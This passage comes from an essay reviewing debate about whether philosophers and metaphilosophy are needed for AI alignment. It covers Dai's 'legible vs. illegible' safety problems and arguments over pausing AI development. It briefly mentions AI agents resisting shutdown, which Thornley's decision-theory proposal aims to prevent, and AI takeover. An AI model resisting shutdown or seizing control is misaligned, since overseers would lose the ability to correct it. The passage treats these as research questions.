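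Dai replied to MacAskill that philosophers would help more if they studied the familiar problems as they apply to AI. Many decision theorists look for the theory that best fits intuitions about how humans should choose, but an AI developer needs to know what would happen if an AI followed a theory, and whether people would prefer that to a rival theory's results. Two theories can agree about almost every choice a person faces and still disagree about how an AI should deal with thousands of copies of itself. Dai also wanted philosophers to point alignment researchers to relevant results in the literature. MacAskill agreed there was a lot of work to do there.

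### A rival list

Richard Ngo, whom the podcast Manifold introduces as an independent AI researcher and philosopher, agreed that philosophers could make important contributions but wanted them to work on almost entirely different things. He had three priorities:

1. Explain what agency and goal-directed behaviour are, and how they relate to intelligence.
2. Set out the arguments that advanced AI is dangerous as rigorously as possible, with their assumptions.
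3. Examine the assumption that people can split difficult thinking into small pieces.

The third concerns two proposals for supervising AIs that know more than their supervisors. In debate, two AIs argue against each other and a person judges. In iterated distillation and amplification, many assistants each handle a small part of a hard question, and developers train a new AI on their combined work. Both proposals work only if small steps, each simple enough for a person to follow, can add up to any conclusion worth reaching. Dai agreed that this belonged on the list and had meant to include it under metaphilosophy.

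The second priority also overlaps with Dai's list. Dai thinks advanced AI is dangerous partly because it may speed up other intellectual work more than philosophy, so a rigorous case for the danger would have to cover the forecasting question. Ngo accepted this, though he had been thinking mainly of better-known arguments, such as those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Ngo and Dai disagreed about agency. Ngo wanted to build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting something by treating it as a rational agent. He thought the important question was when this is useful, and that definitions based on utility functions, which score outcomes by how much an agent wants them, were little help. Dai found such definitions intuitive and pointed to their success in economics. Their known weakness is that any system, even a rock, maximises a function that gives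 a score of one to whatever the system actually does and zero to everything else. Economists avoid this problem by restricting what people can want, for instance to goods and money, but it is less clear what restrictions would suit an unfamiliar AI. Dai was also sympathetic to defining an agent as a computation that is trying to achieve something in the world, provided someone could spell out what "trying" means.

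Ngo endorsed work on all of Dai's problems but ranked his own higher. By October 2019, his *Technical AGI safety research outside AI* had listed 30 questions that would probably need expertise from outside the field. Another reader most wanted philosophers to ask when people should be sad about an AI takeover and when they should be happy. If some kinds of AI would make acceptable successors, developers could try to build those instead of aligned AI.

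### Six years later

The list got some attention. A forum moderator featured it, but suggested that more detail on each item would make it more useful. Someone with a philosophy doctorate, who had not realised that their training might help, wrote to Dai privately. Arden Koehler, who had written the 80,000 Hours career review, revised it and wanted to link to the list. But she was reluctant to recommend grants for independent research, because she thought they would rarely be the right choice. Dai replied that safety organisations might not hire someone with mainly a philosophy background until they had proved their value through independent work.

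In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) analysed in *How Well Does RL Scale?* how much AI models gain from more reinforcement learning, which trains them by rewarding success. Dai appreciated the work but thought it a bad sign that Ord was doing it, because very few people had both philosophical training and an interest in AI risk, and this research didn't need the training. In Dai's view, either Ord was misjudging how to spend his time, or the world had such urgent problems that even its few suitable philosophers had to put off the work they had trained for.

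Ord was unsure himself, and was dividing his research time about evenly between studies of this kind and more philosophical work, which he suspected was generally more important. But it was easier to show progress on the studies, more people wanted them, and his job at Oxford required research that others found useful.

Dai then reported that a few philosophers had called the 2019 list helpful or said they might work on some of the problems, but Dai knew of no concrete follow-ups. Ord thought that 99% of academic philosophers had never heard of these possibilities and wouldn't change their life's work if they had. Perhaps 50 philosophers were engaged with effective altruism or AI safety. Some, including MacAskill and Joe Carlsmith, had worked on several of the listed topics. The others either hadn't seen the list or weren't convinced that its problems were the best use of their time.

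Ord had also done some related work, on infinite quantities in ethics and decision theory. Suppose one world has infinitely many people with one unit of welfare each, and another is the same except that the second person has none. Ordinary addition gives both worlds the same infinite total, as if the loss didn't matter. Ord's method, which he explains in replies collected in *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, uses the running totals instead. These are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on for the first world, and 1, 1, 2, 3 and so on for the second. The first sequence represents an infinite number, ω, and the second represents ω − 1, so the second world is worse by exactly one unit. But running totals depend on the order of counting. If people with one unit alternate with people who have none, the total grows by an average of half a unit per person. If the same people are counted in a different order,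 with two happy people for every unhappy one, it grows by two-thirds. Ord's method therefore makes progress on one of Dai's problems, but choosing the order of counting remains a philosophical question.

Lack of worry about AI can't be the whole reason for the shortage. Dale and Saad note that David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett, Hilary Greaves and other well-known philosophers signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Ord put more weight on demand. He thought people in AI had little desire for philosophical work and wouldn't use it when deploying their systems unless its author also worked hard to meet the right people and persuade them to take it seriously.

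Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who moved to AI safety full-time, seriously considered working on Dai's kind of question but decided against it. Each question requires reading at least ten papers closely and probably writing a book that few people will read. The author will probably end up with a best guess, not a confident answer, and even a confident answer won't convince colleagues whose basic intuitions differ. In population ethics and decision theory, philosophers have proved that every possible answer has some unwelcome implication, so people have to choose which implication to accept.

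Thornley's example was Derek Parfit, who spent decades on *On What Matters* trying to settle the questions of ethics and metaethics and get other philosophers to agree, but very few did. Thornley thought this was largely because of intuitions that argument couldn't change. Parfit's colleague Bernard Williams, for instance, lacked the concept of a normative reason that Parfit relied on. The example shows how hard it is to win agreement, but not that Parfit was wrong or that his work would be useless to someone designing an AI.

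Thornley now uses ideas from decision theory to design and train safer AI agents. In one proposal, an agent prefers one future to another only if it runs for the same length of time in both, which should leave it with no reason to resist shutdown. This work resembles the transfer of results that Dai asked for in 2019, and it doesn't require anyone to settle the underlying debates.

Another commenter, Michael Dickens, drew the opposite lesson from Thornley's account. He argued that if the problems are this hard, people need to slow AI development to allow time to solve them. Thornley agreed that the problems were very important but was more optimistic about waiting for AI help. He expected aligned AIs to be obedient assistants without philosophical views of their own to act on. They could map a whole debate, including every position, the serious objections to each, the replies, and the objections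 to those replies. Human philosophers spend entire careers filling in a small part of such a map, and others can't fully trust even that part.

Dai answered that the map grows exponentially. If every argument has five replies, the tenth round alone contains nearly ten million. Someone has to judge which branches are worth following, and philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. People might also be tempted to let the AIs draw the conclusions, especially if fast technical progress kept raising urgent questions. Thornley had himself observed that checking philosophy isn't much quicker than producing it, which makes it harder for people to rely on an AI's map.

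Dai conceded that many of the listed problems were probably not the best choice for an individual researcher. In 2019 Dai had still hoped that a large share of philosophers would join a civilisation-wide effort with enough time and money, so tried to list every relevant problem without ranking them. By November 2025 Dai wanted philosophers to start by making the problems clearer to other people.

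### A reactor without physicists

Dai compared AI companies' alignment teams to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. The teams had almost no professional philosophers to oversee or advise them and relied on their own philosophical beliefs. Dai thought their position was in one way worse than the engineers', because ethics, unlike physics, has no settled results to learn. Companies might be wary of philosophers because of bioethics, where Dai thought professional oversight had worked badly. Dai's example was the ban on trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers with COVID. But Dai took a shortage of good philosophers as a sign that civilisation was not ready for advanced AI, rather than a reason to proceed without them.

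The only exception Dai knew of was Amanda Askell, who in *About Me* describes herself as a philosopher working on AI alignment at Anthropic. Her doctoral thesis was on infinite ethics, one of Dai's headings, and she had earlier worked on debate at OpenAI, which is relevant to Ngo's third priority. But Thornley knew of at least a few philosophers working on alignment at Anthropic, and Carlsmith was working there by January 2026. Ngo had worked on OpenAI's governance team before resigning. Nobody in the exchange gave a count for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Alignment teams had more philosophers than Dai knew of, but a few at one company could still be far too few for the work Dai had in mind.

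The comparison with physicists also assumes that philosophers have comparable expertise to offer. One commenter argued that academic philosophers have historically lacked the right tools, rather than being bad at their jobs. On this view, theoretical computer science, especially the theory of AI, finally makes philosophical problems tractable by restating them. The commenter thought researchers should develop a single theory of agents, because it makes little sense to study values apart from what they do in an agent's mind, or decisions apart from their purpose. The commenter also warned against dismissing real puzzles such as Newcomb's problem and against rejecting every useful idea whose foundations are incomplete.

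This approach suits decision theory, where a researcher can formally describe an agent and work out what it does. It is less obviously suited to consciousness or fairness, because a formal definition of either could be precise and still miss what people meant. Someone would have to judge whether it did. Philosophers have practice at finding such failures, so they could be useful on an alignment team even without settled results to teach.

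Another commenter thought academic philosophy was mostly unfit for the task because it publishes slowly and awards prestige for the wrong things. The commenter thought it would be easier to make capable alignment researchers better at philosophy than to persuade established academics to change subject. That could begin with convincing researchers that the philosophical problems are real, hard and important, and perhaps with recruiting philosophy graduates. Ord's remark that it usually takes hours of engagement to have any chance of changing someone's life's work supports this plan. But the commenter shared Dai's view that alignment researchers tend to underestimate how hard the problems are, so they may see little reason to train in philosophy.

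## Whether the problem is neglected and how high it should rank

When Dai complains that people neglect philosophical competence, he is claiming that few people work on it, that the people who decide when to release AI can't see the problem, and that it deserves more effort than it gets. Each claim needs its own evidence. Few people may work on a problem because it is unimportant or hopeless, and a problem could still lack researchers even if every minister understood it.

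### Who works on it

In 2023, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai reported that virtually nobody else was interested in metaphilosophy or in making AIs philosophically competent. Dai had listened to all the recent podcasts on AI risk that a search turned up, and no guest had raised the subject even once. Dai also described the positions of four acquaintances, mostly from private conversations and without naming them:

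- **Person A** expects the first human-level general AI to gain a big lead. If it is aligned, it can soon copy human minds into software and leave the philosophical questions to them.
- **Person B** thinks philosophical competence won't be very hard to achieve and has an unpublished idea for it, but is too busy to discuss it.
- **Person C** keeps metaphilosophy in mind while working mostly on other safety problems.
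- **Person D** considers the problem important and too neglected, but is better suited to working on intent alignment.

Four acquaintances are too few to generalise from, but their reasons show how a gap can persist among people who take the problem seriously. A and B expect it to be easy, and D relies on a division of labour in which nobody is doing the other part.

Dai thought about funding a prize but held back, partly because he feared attracting weak thinkers and seeming to buy attention for the idea. The following April, Cotton-Barratt (2024) announced one with the research group AI Impacts, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. It offered $25,000 for essays submitted by 14 July 2024, on a subject that Cotton-Barratt said was poorly understood and received little attention.

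The competition drew 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. The judges were Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, Linh Chi Nguyen, who studies how AIs make decisions, and the philosophers Bradford Saad and David Manley. Dai had also agreed to judge but withdrew because of timing. The organisers had planned a $10,000 first prize, but the judges spread the money more evenly, giving $7,000 to Rudolf Laine, $6,000 to Thane Ruthenis, $4,000 to Chris Leong, $3,000 to Gabriel Recchia and $500 to each of ten runners-up. AI Impacts (2024) published prize-winning essays that October.

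Of the four main winners, Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* came closest to Dai's question. Ruthenis argued that philosophy can't attract more researchers and funding, or be automated, until someone defines it precisely. He defined it as the search for concepts that divide reality into parts people can study separately, like those philosophers once found for physics and psychology. Saad thought this covered only a fairly narrow part of philosophy, and two judges advised reading the essay critically. The competition showed that a modest sum could attract interest within three months, but it did not create a lasting research programme.

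Forethought's work has been more sustained. In 2025 its researchers examined which problems people could leave to an aligned superintelligence, and warned against leaving all of them to it. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* (March 2026) lists eight projects, roughly in order of Forethought's enthusiasm for them. The second is to make AIs better at large strategic and philosophical questions, partly by collecting training data and building tests. Forethought expects skill in philosophy to keep lagging behind skills that are easier to train. It said it was very interested in this project but was actively working on two others, the evaluation of AI character and the governance of space.

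*AI for AI for epistemics* (Forethought, April 2026) cited Dai's writing on metaphilosophy and agreed that the concern was crucial. Dai asked why even people who shared the concern seldom talked about solving metaphilosophy. One of the article's authors replied that solving it seemed really difficult, and that they aimed to take steps that would help somewhat and might be enough with some luck. Dai worried that company leaders would read such an article, conclude that the problem was manageable and press ahead. The author thought readers would not mistake a few promising steps for a complete solution, just as they would not in an article on climate change. Dai answered that readers already know roughly how large a problem climate change is.

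By 2026, several people were working on how to make AIs reason better about philosophy. Far fewer seem to have been studying what good philosophical reasoning is, so the claim of neglect is stronger for metaphilosophy than for philosophical competence in AI.

### Legible and illegible problems

Dai had wanted more philosophers in alignment, yet felt inexplicably bad on hearing that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on it. Trying to explain this feeling led Dai to the argument of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). A safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. It is illegible if they find it obscure or hard to understand, or if it falls in a common blind spot. Dai reasons as follows:

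1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI, or allow its release, while a legible problem appears unsolved.
2. They may well release it while an illegible problem is unsolved, because they don't know there is anything to wait for.
3. Solving legible problems therefore brings the release forward.
4. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the illegible problems.
5. Extra work on legible problems may therefore do little to prevent an existential catastrophe, or even make one more likely.

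Some invented dates show how this could happen. Suppose leaders will release a superintelligence as soon as researchers have solved every problem the leaders can see. At the current pace, that will happen in 2032, and a smaller group will solve a hidden problem in 2031. If donors pay for extra work on the visible problems and researchers finish in 2029, the leaders will release the AI that year, two years before the smaller group solves the hidden problem.

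If someone had made the hidden problem visible by 2029, the leaders would have waited until 2031. More generally, let *V* be the year researchers solve the visible problems and *H* the year they solve the hidden one. Leaders who can't see the hidden problem release the AI in year *V*, which is safe only if *H* is no later than *V*. If they can see it, they wait until the later of the two years, which is safe regardless of the dates.

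This is why Dai ranks making illegible problems legible above trying to solve any problem directly. A solution also has to get into the finished AI, and leaders who don't see the problem have little reason to include it. Dai adds that work on a problem can turn from useful to harmful once leaders understand it, if other problems are still hidden. In that case, Dai thinks researchers should move on, even if their organisations would rather continue.

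Dai admits that legibility is a matter of degree and that the comparison assumes the problems are equally tractable. Dai also considers alignment researcher Paul Christiano's counterargument that people may have to solve a legible problem first to learn how to solve a less legible one. For example, aligning current models might teach researchers how to align much stronger ones. Dai responds by asking whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

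On 9 November 2025 Dai listed the problems Dai had tried to make legible over the years, under four headings: philosophical problems, faults in particular philosophical and alignment ideas, dangers from the way human nature interacts with AI, and strategy. Metaphilosophy is under the first heading. The need for philosophically competent AI is under strategy, because AIs will help with safety research and because a civilisation with advanced AI could make catastrophic philosophical errors. Dai said this need was still largely illegible and therefore neglected.

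Dai felt somewhat hopeless about explaining the whole list to everyone who mattered. Future AI advisers might be able to do it, but many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would need philosophical competence, and its absence is what they were supposed to explain. It might be more effective to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems they can't see, so that they stop basing decisions only on the ones they can see.

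The evidence that leaders can't see the problem is weak. It is mostly Dai's impressions and a philosopher's remark he cited that AI researchers have little appetite for such work. Nobody in the discussion had surveyed executives or officials. Carlsmith's essay shows that at least one person at Anthropic sees the problem clearly. One commenter suggested that Carlsmith could make hidden problems visible to his colleagues, and Dai hoped he would.

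### Whether seeing the problem would change anything

Several readers doubted that leaders wait for safety problems to be solved. One recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies to release a system even if someone clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophic problems.

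Dai replied that the argument still applies to whichever problems do hold up a release, such as a model's ability to help terrorists make weapons. The warning about solving those problems therefore stands, but the case for making other problems visible is weaker, because if leaders ignore most of the problems they can see, showing them one more will gain little time.

Carlsmith's own job may be a counterexample. A commenter thought Anthropic was very unlikely to delay a model because of a mediocre "model spec", the document that sets out how a model should behave, so if Carlsmith did not work on the spec, it would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. The commenter added that a problem is often easiest to solve once it is visible, because researchers can then run experiments on it.

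Another objector argued that companies already understand enough, and would reject even a complete theory of ethics and metaphilosophy if using it cost them money. On this view, a truly aligned AI would fail in the market because it would refuse to put masses of people out of work or fill the internet with rubbish. The objector wanted to reduce the companies' power from outside, through protests, lawsuits and wider access to AI.

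Another commenter answered that the heads of the main AI companies would gladly accept a way to avoid losing control of AI, since losing control would kill them too. That reply is less convincing for philosophy, because a company can profit for years from an AI that is wrong about consciousness. Dai was unsure how much of the problem comes from conflicting interests and how much from mistakes, but doubted that spreading AI more widely would help. The new owners would still compete, and Dai did not expect the average person to care more about metaphilosophy than a typical company head does. Dai thought the solution had to override markets, for instance through international agreements and government bans.

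A reader of the same list asked for a clear story of how each problem could lead to catastrophe even if the AI is aligned in the ordinary sense and accepts correction. The reader argued that the longer people go without finding such a story, the more likely the problem is to be harmless, and suggested recording how many hours people had spent looking. This is a fair test, but Dai's 2023 account suggests that few people had looked. Forethought has since given a short version of such a story, in which people or AIs hand over the universe to digital minds that are not conscious. It is less vivid than a story about a rogue AI because it could happen without anyone ever noticing that something had gone wrong.

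### Survival first, and a narrower goal

Leahy, the company founder who had questioned whether philosophy has a right method, also thought it was the wrong time to work on metaphilosophy. Like Dai, he had moved to increasingly abstract questions, but he then "jumped back down". He called metaphilosophy important but less urgent than government regulation and AI safety, because he expected everyone to die unless people made very fast progress on those. He also thought advocates would lose influence if they raised such a strange topic with, for example, a politician worried about jobs.

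Dai replied that extinction is not the worst possible outcome. From a selfish point of view, Dai was a bit more afraid of surviving into a dystopia run by a superintelligence aligned only in a narrow technical sense. Dai thought better philosophy was already urgent because deciding how much weight to give that danger is itself a philosophical question. Leahy considered such outcomes extremely unlikely and thought ordinary decent values would be enough to avoid most of them.

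Leahy also argued that people reason badly through long chains of abstract argument unless they keep testing their ideas against reality. He gave the example of physicists, who build particle accelerators, and said he expected to learn more philosophy by running a company than by thinking in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and who had ever succeeded that way. Leahy said that practical work had made him less confused about his own values and about how to make decisions, but he named no philosophical problem that anyone had solved that way. His argument is a better case for practical experience as training for philosophers than as a substitute for philosophy.

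They disagreed less about policy. Dai chose to study metaphilosophy because it seemed less likely to do harm than any other AI-related work Dai could do, a reason Leahy respected. Leahy also thought a few more years or decades would allow real progress on both philosophy and institutions.

Leahy had complained that "metaphilosophy" is so broad that anyone who thinks hard enough about anything will arrive at it. In a July 2026 thread, another critic made a similar complaint. This critic accepted some work on metaphilosophy but wanted it to have a far narrower goal than perfect answers to everything. Otherwise, the critic argued, people might set themselves an impossible problem and then use its difficulty to justify an AI pause, despite the serious downsides of a pause. The critic thought philosophy and politics together could probably secure 80–90% of the future's value much more easily than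 all of it.

The other person in the exchange replied that safety researchers should spread their efforts, and asked whether even one full-time person on metaphilosophy would be too many. If people's ways of judging plans are badly wrong, someone should be examining them, and narrowing that task too early would bring back the assumptions under examination. The critic agreed that the work deserved a place. The argument for spreading effort is a good argument for moving from almost nobody to a few people, but it can't establish that metaphilosophy should rank above other safety work or that its difficulty justifies a pause.

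### A pause first

Dai's first choice is to pause or stop AI development, and metaphilosophy is only part of the case for doing so. Dai wants to make philosophical competence legible partly to win support for this. Improving AI's philosophical ability is part of the fallback plan. Dai accepts that people will have to solve the problem eventually, but would rather they wait until humans are smarter on average and understand philosophy better.

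One objector thought a pause might do ten times as much good if it came later, when AI could help solve the problems. Dai asked why there couldn't be more than one pause, and argued that an early one would set a precedent and give people time to make the next AIs better at philosophy. If people waited, AI's technical skill might already have outpaced its philosophical skill, as Dai fears. AI could also slow philosophy down by producing bad arguments that people found convincing. Dai conceded that the best timing is unclear if governments will only agree to one short pause.

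Dai was surprised that MacAskill preferred a later pause, because MacAskill had estimated that even if humanity survives, the future will on average be worth only 5–10% of what it could be. Dai argued that someone who expects to lose that much should want time to prepare before the early opportunities to improve the future have passed. The Forethought author who had replied to Dai thought a pause would probably help, but that even a very long one would not make the risk very low, because nobody knows whether society's reasoning will get better or worse over several decades.

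Dai has suggested that if there is no pause, skill in high-level strategy might be a more important ability for AIs than philosophical competence, because a good strategic adviser could tell people which questions to ask and how to get leaders to trust the answers.

### The Long Self-Correction

In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (July 2026), Dai tried to say what a pause would be for. People usually want one in order to make AI safer, but Dai thinks the deeper problem is that humans aren't safe enough to build powerful AIs, oversee them or serve as the standard for their values. Dai lists eight human flaws that seem hard to fix even with help from AI:

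1. People have no workable moral framework, since all the main theories have serious problems.
2. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy.
3. They don't realise how bad they are at both.
4. Their morality works in practice as a contest for status, which mostly discourages careful thought.
5. They want power and status, which some can gain only if others lose, and rarely discuss this when planning for the future.
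6. Flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments easily lead them astray.
7. They don't understand the nature of philosophy, so they don't know how to correct many of these flaws even in principle.
8. They don't see how the flaws fit together, so they put too much faith in partial solutions, such as making AI obedient.

Dai's evidence for the third flaw includes FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange whose founder said he wanted to do as much good as possible. One commenter saw only fraud and bad incentives at FTX, and thought the main obstacle was people's inability to coordinate on a large scale, which Dai had left off the list. The omission matters because nobody can start a long correction until governments agree to stop and keep to the agreement.

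Dai hopes that humans have somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long time and could continue if nobody gained the power to stop them permanently. Another commenter attributed the progress to machines, which made slavery less useful, and cameras, which made public kindness more rewarding. The commenter thought people's treatment of animals showed how little they had changed underneath. If so, further moral progress may depend more on technology and incentives than on time.

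Dai contrasts the idea with the Long Reflection, which seems to imply that humanity's main problem is a lack of time to think. Ord, who helped develop that proposal, saw the two as parts of the same thing. Dai had described the abilities people would need to improve during a Long Reflection, and Ord would add scientific knowledge of what humanity can achieve and at what cost. Both want the process to happen before superintelligence. Ord would delay only radical steps, such as superintelligence or settling the galaxy, and let people develop narrower tools like theorem provers in the meantime.

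Ord and Dai still disagree about the order of events. Ord would first protect humanity from immediate threats to its survival and then have it reflect, ideally for thousands of years. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until these flaws are mostly corrected, because people who still have them could commit to a wrong path or stop reflecting early out of overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice them, and points out that philosophy has advanced for three thousand years without a formal plan. He is very sympathetic to Dai's position but not fully convinced, and isn't sure how to give a clear meaning to the claim that humans are bad at philosophy.
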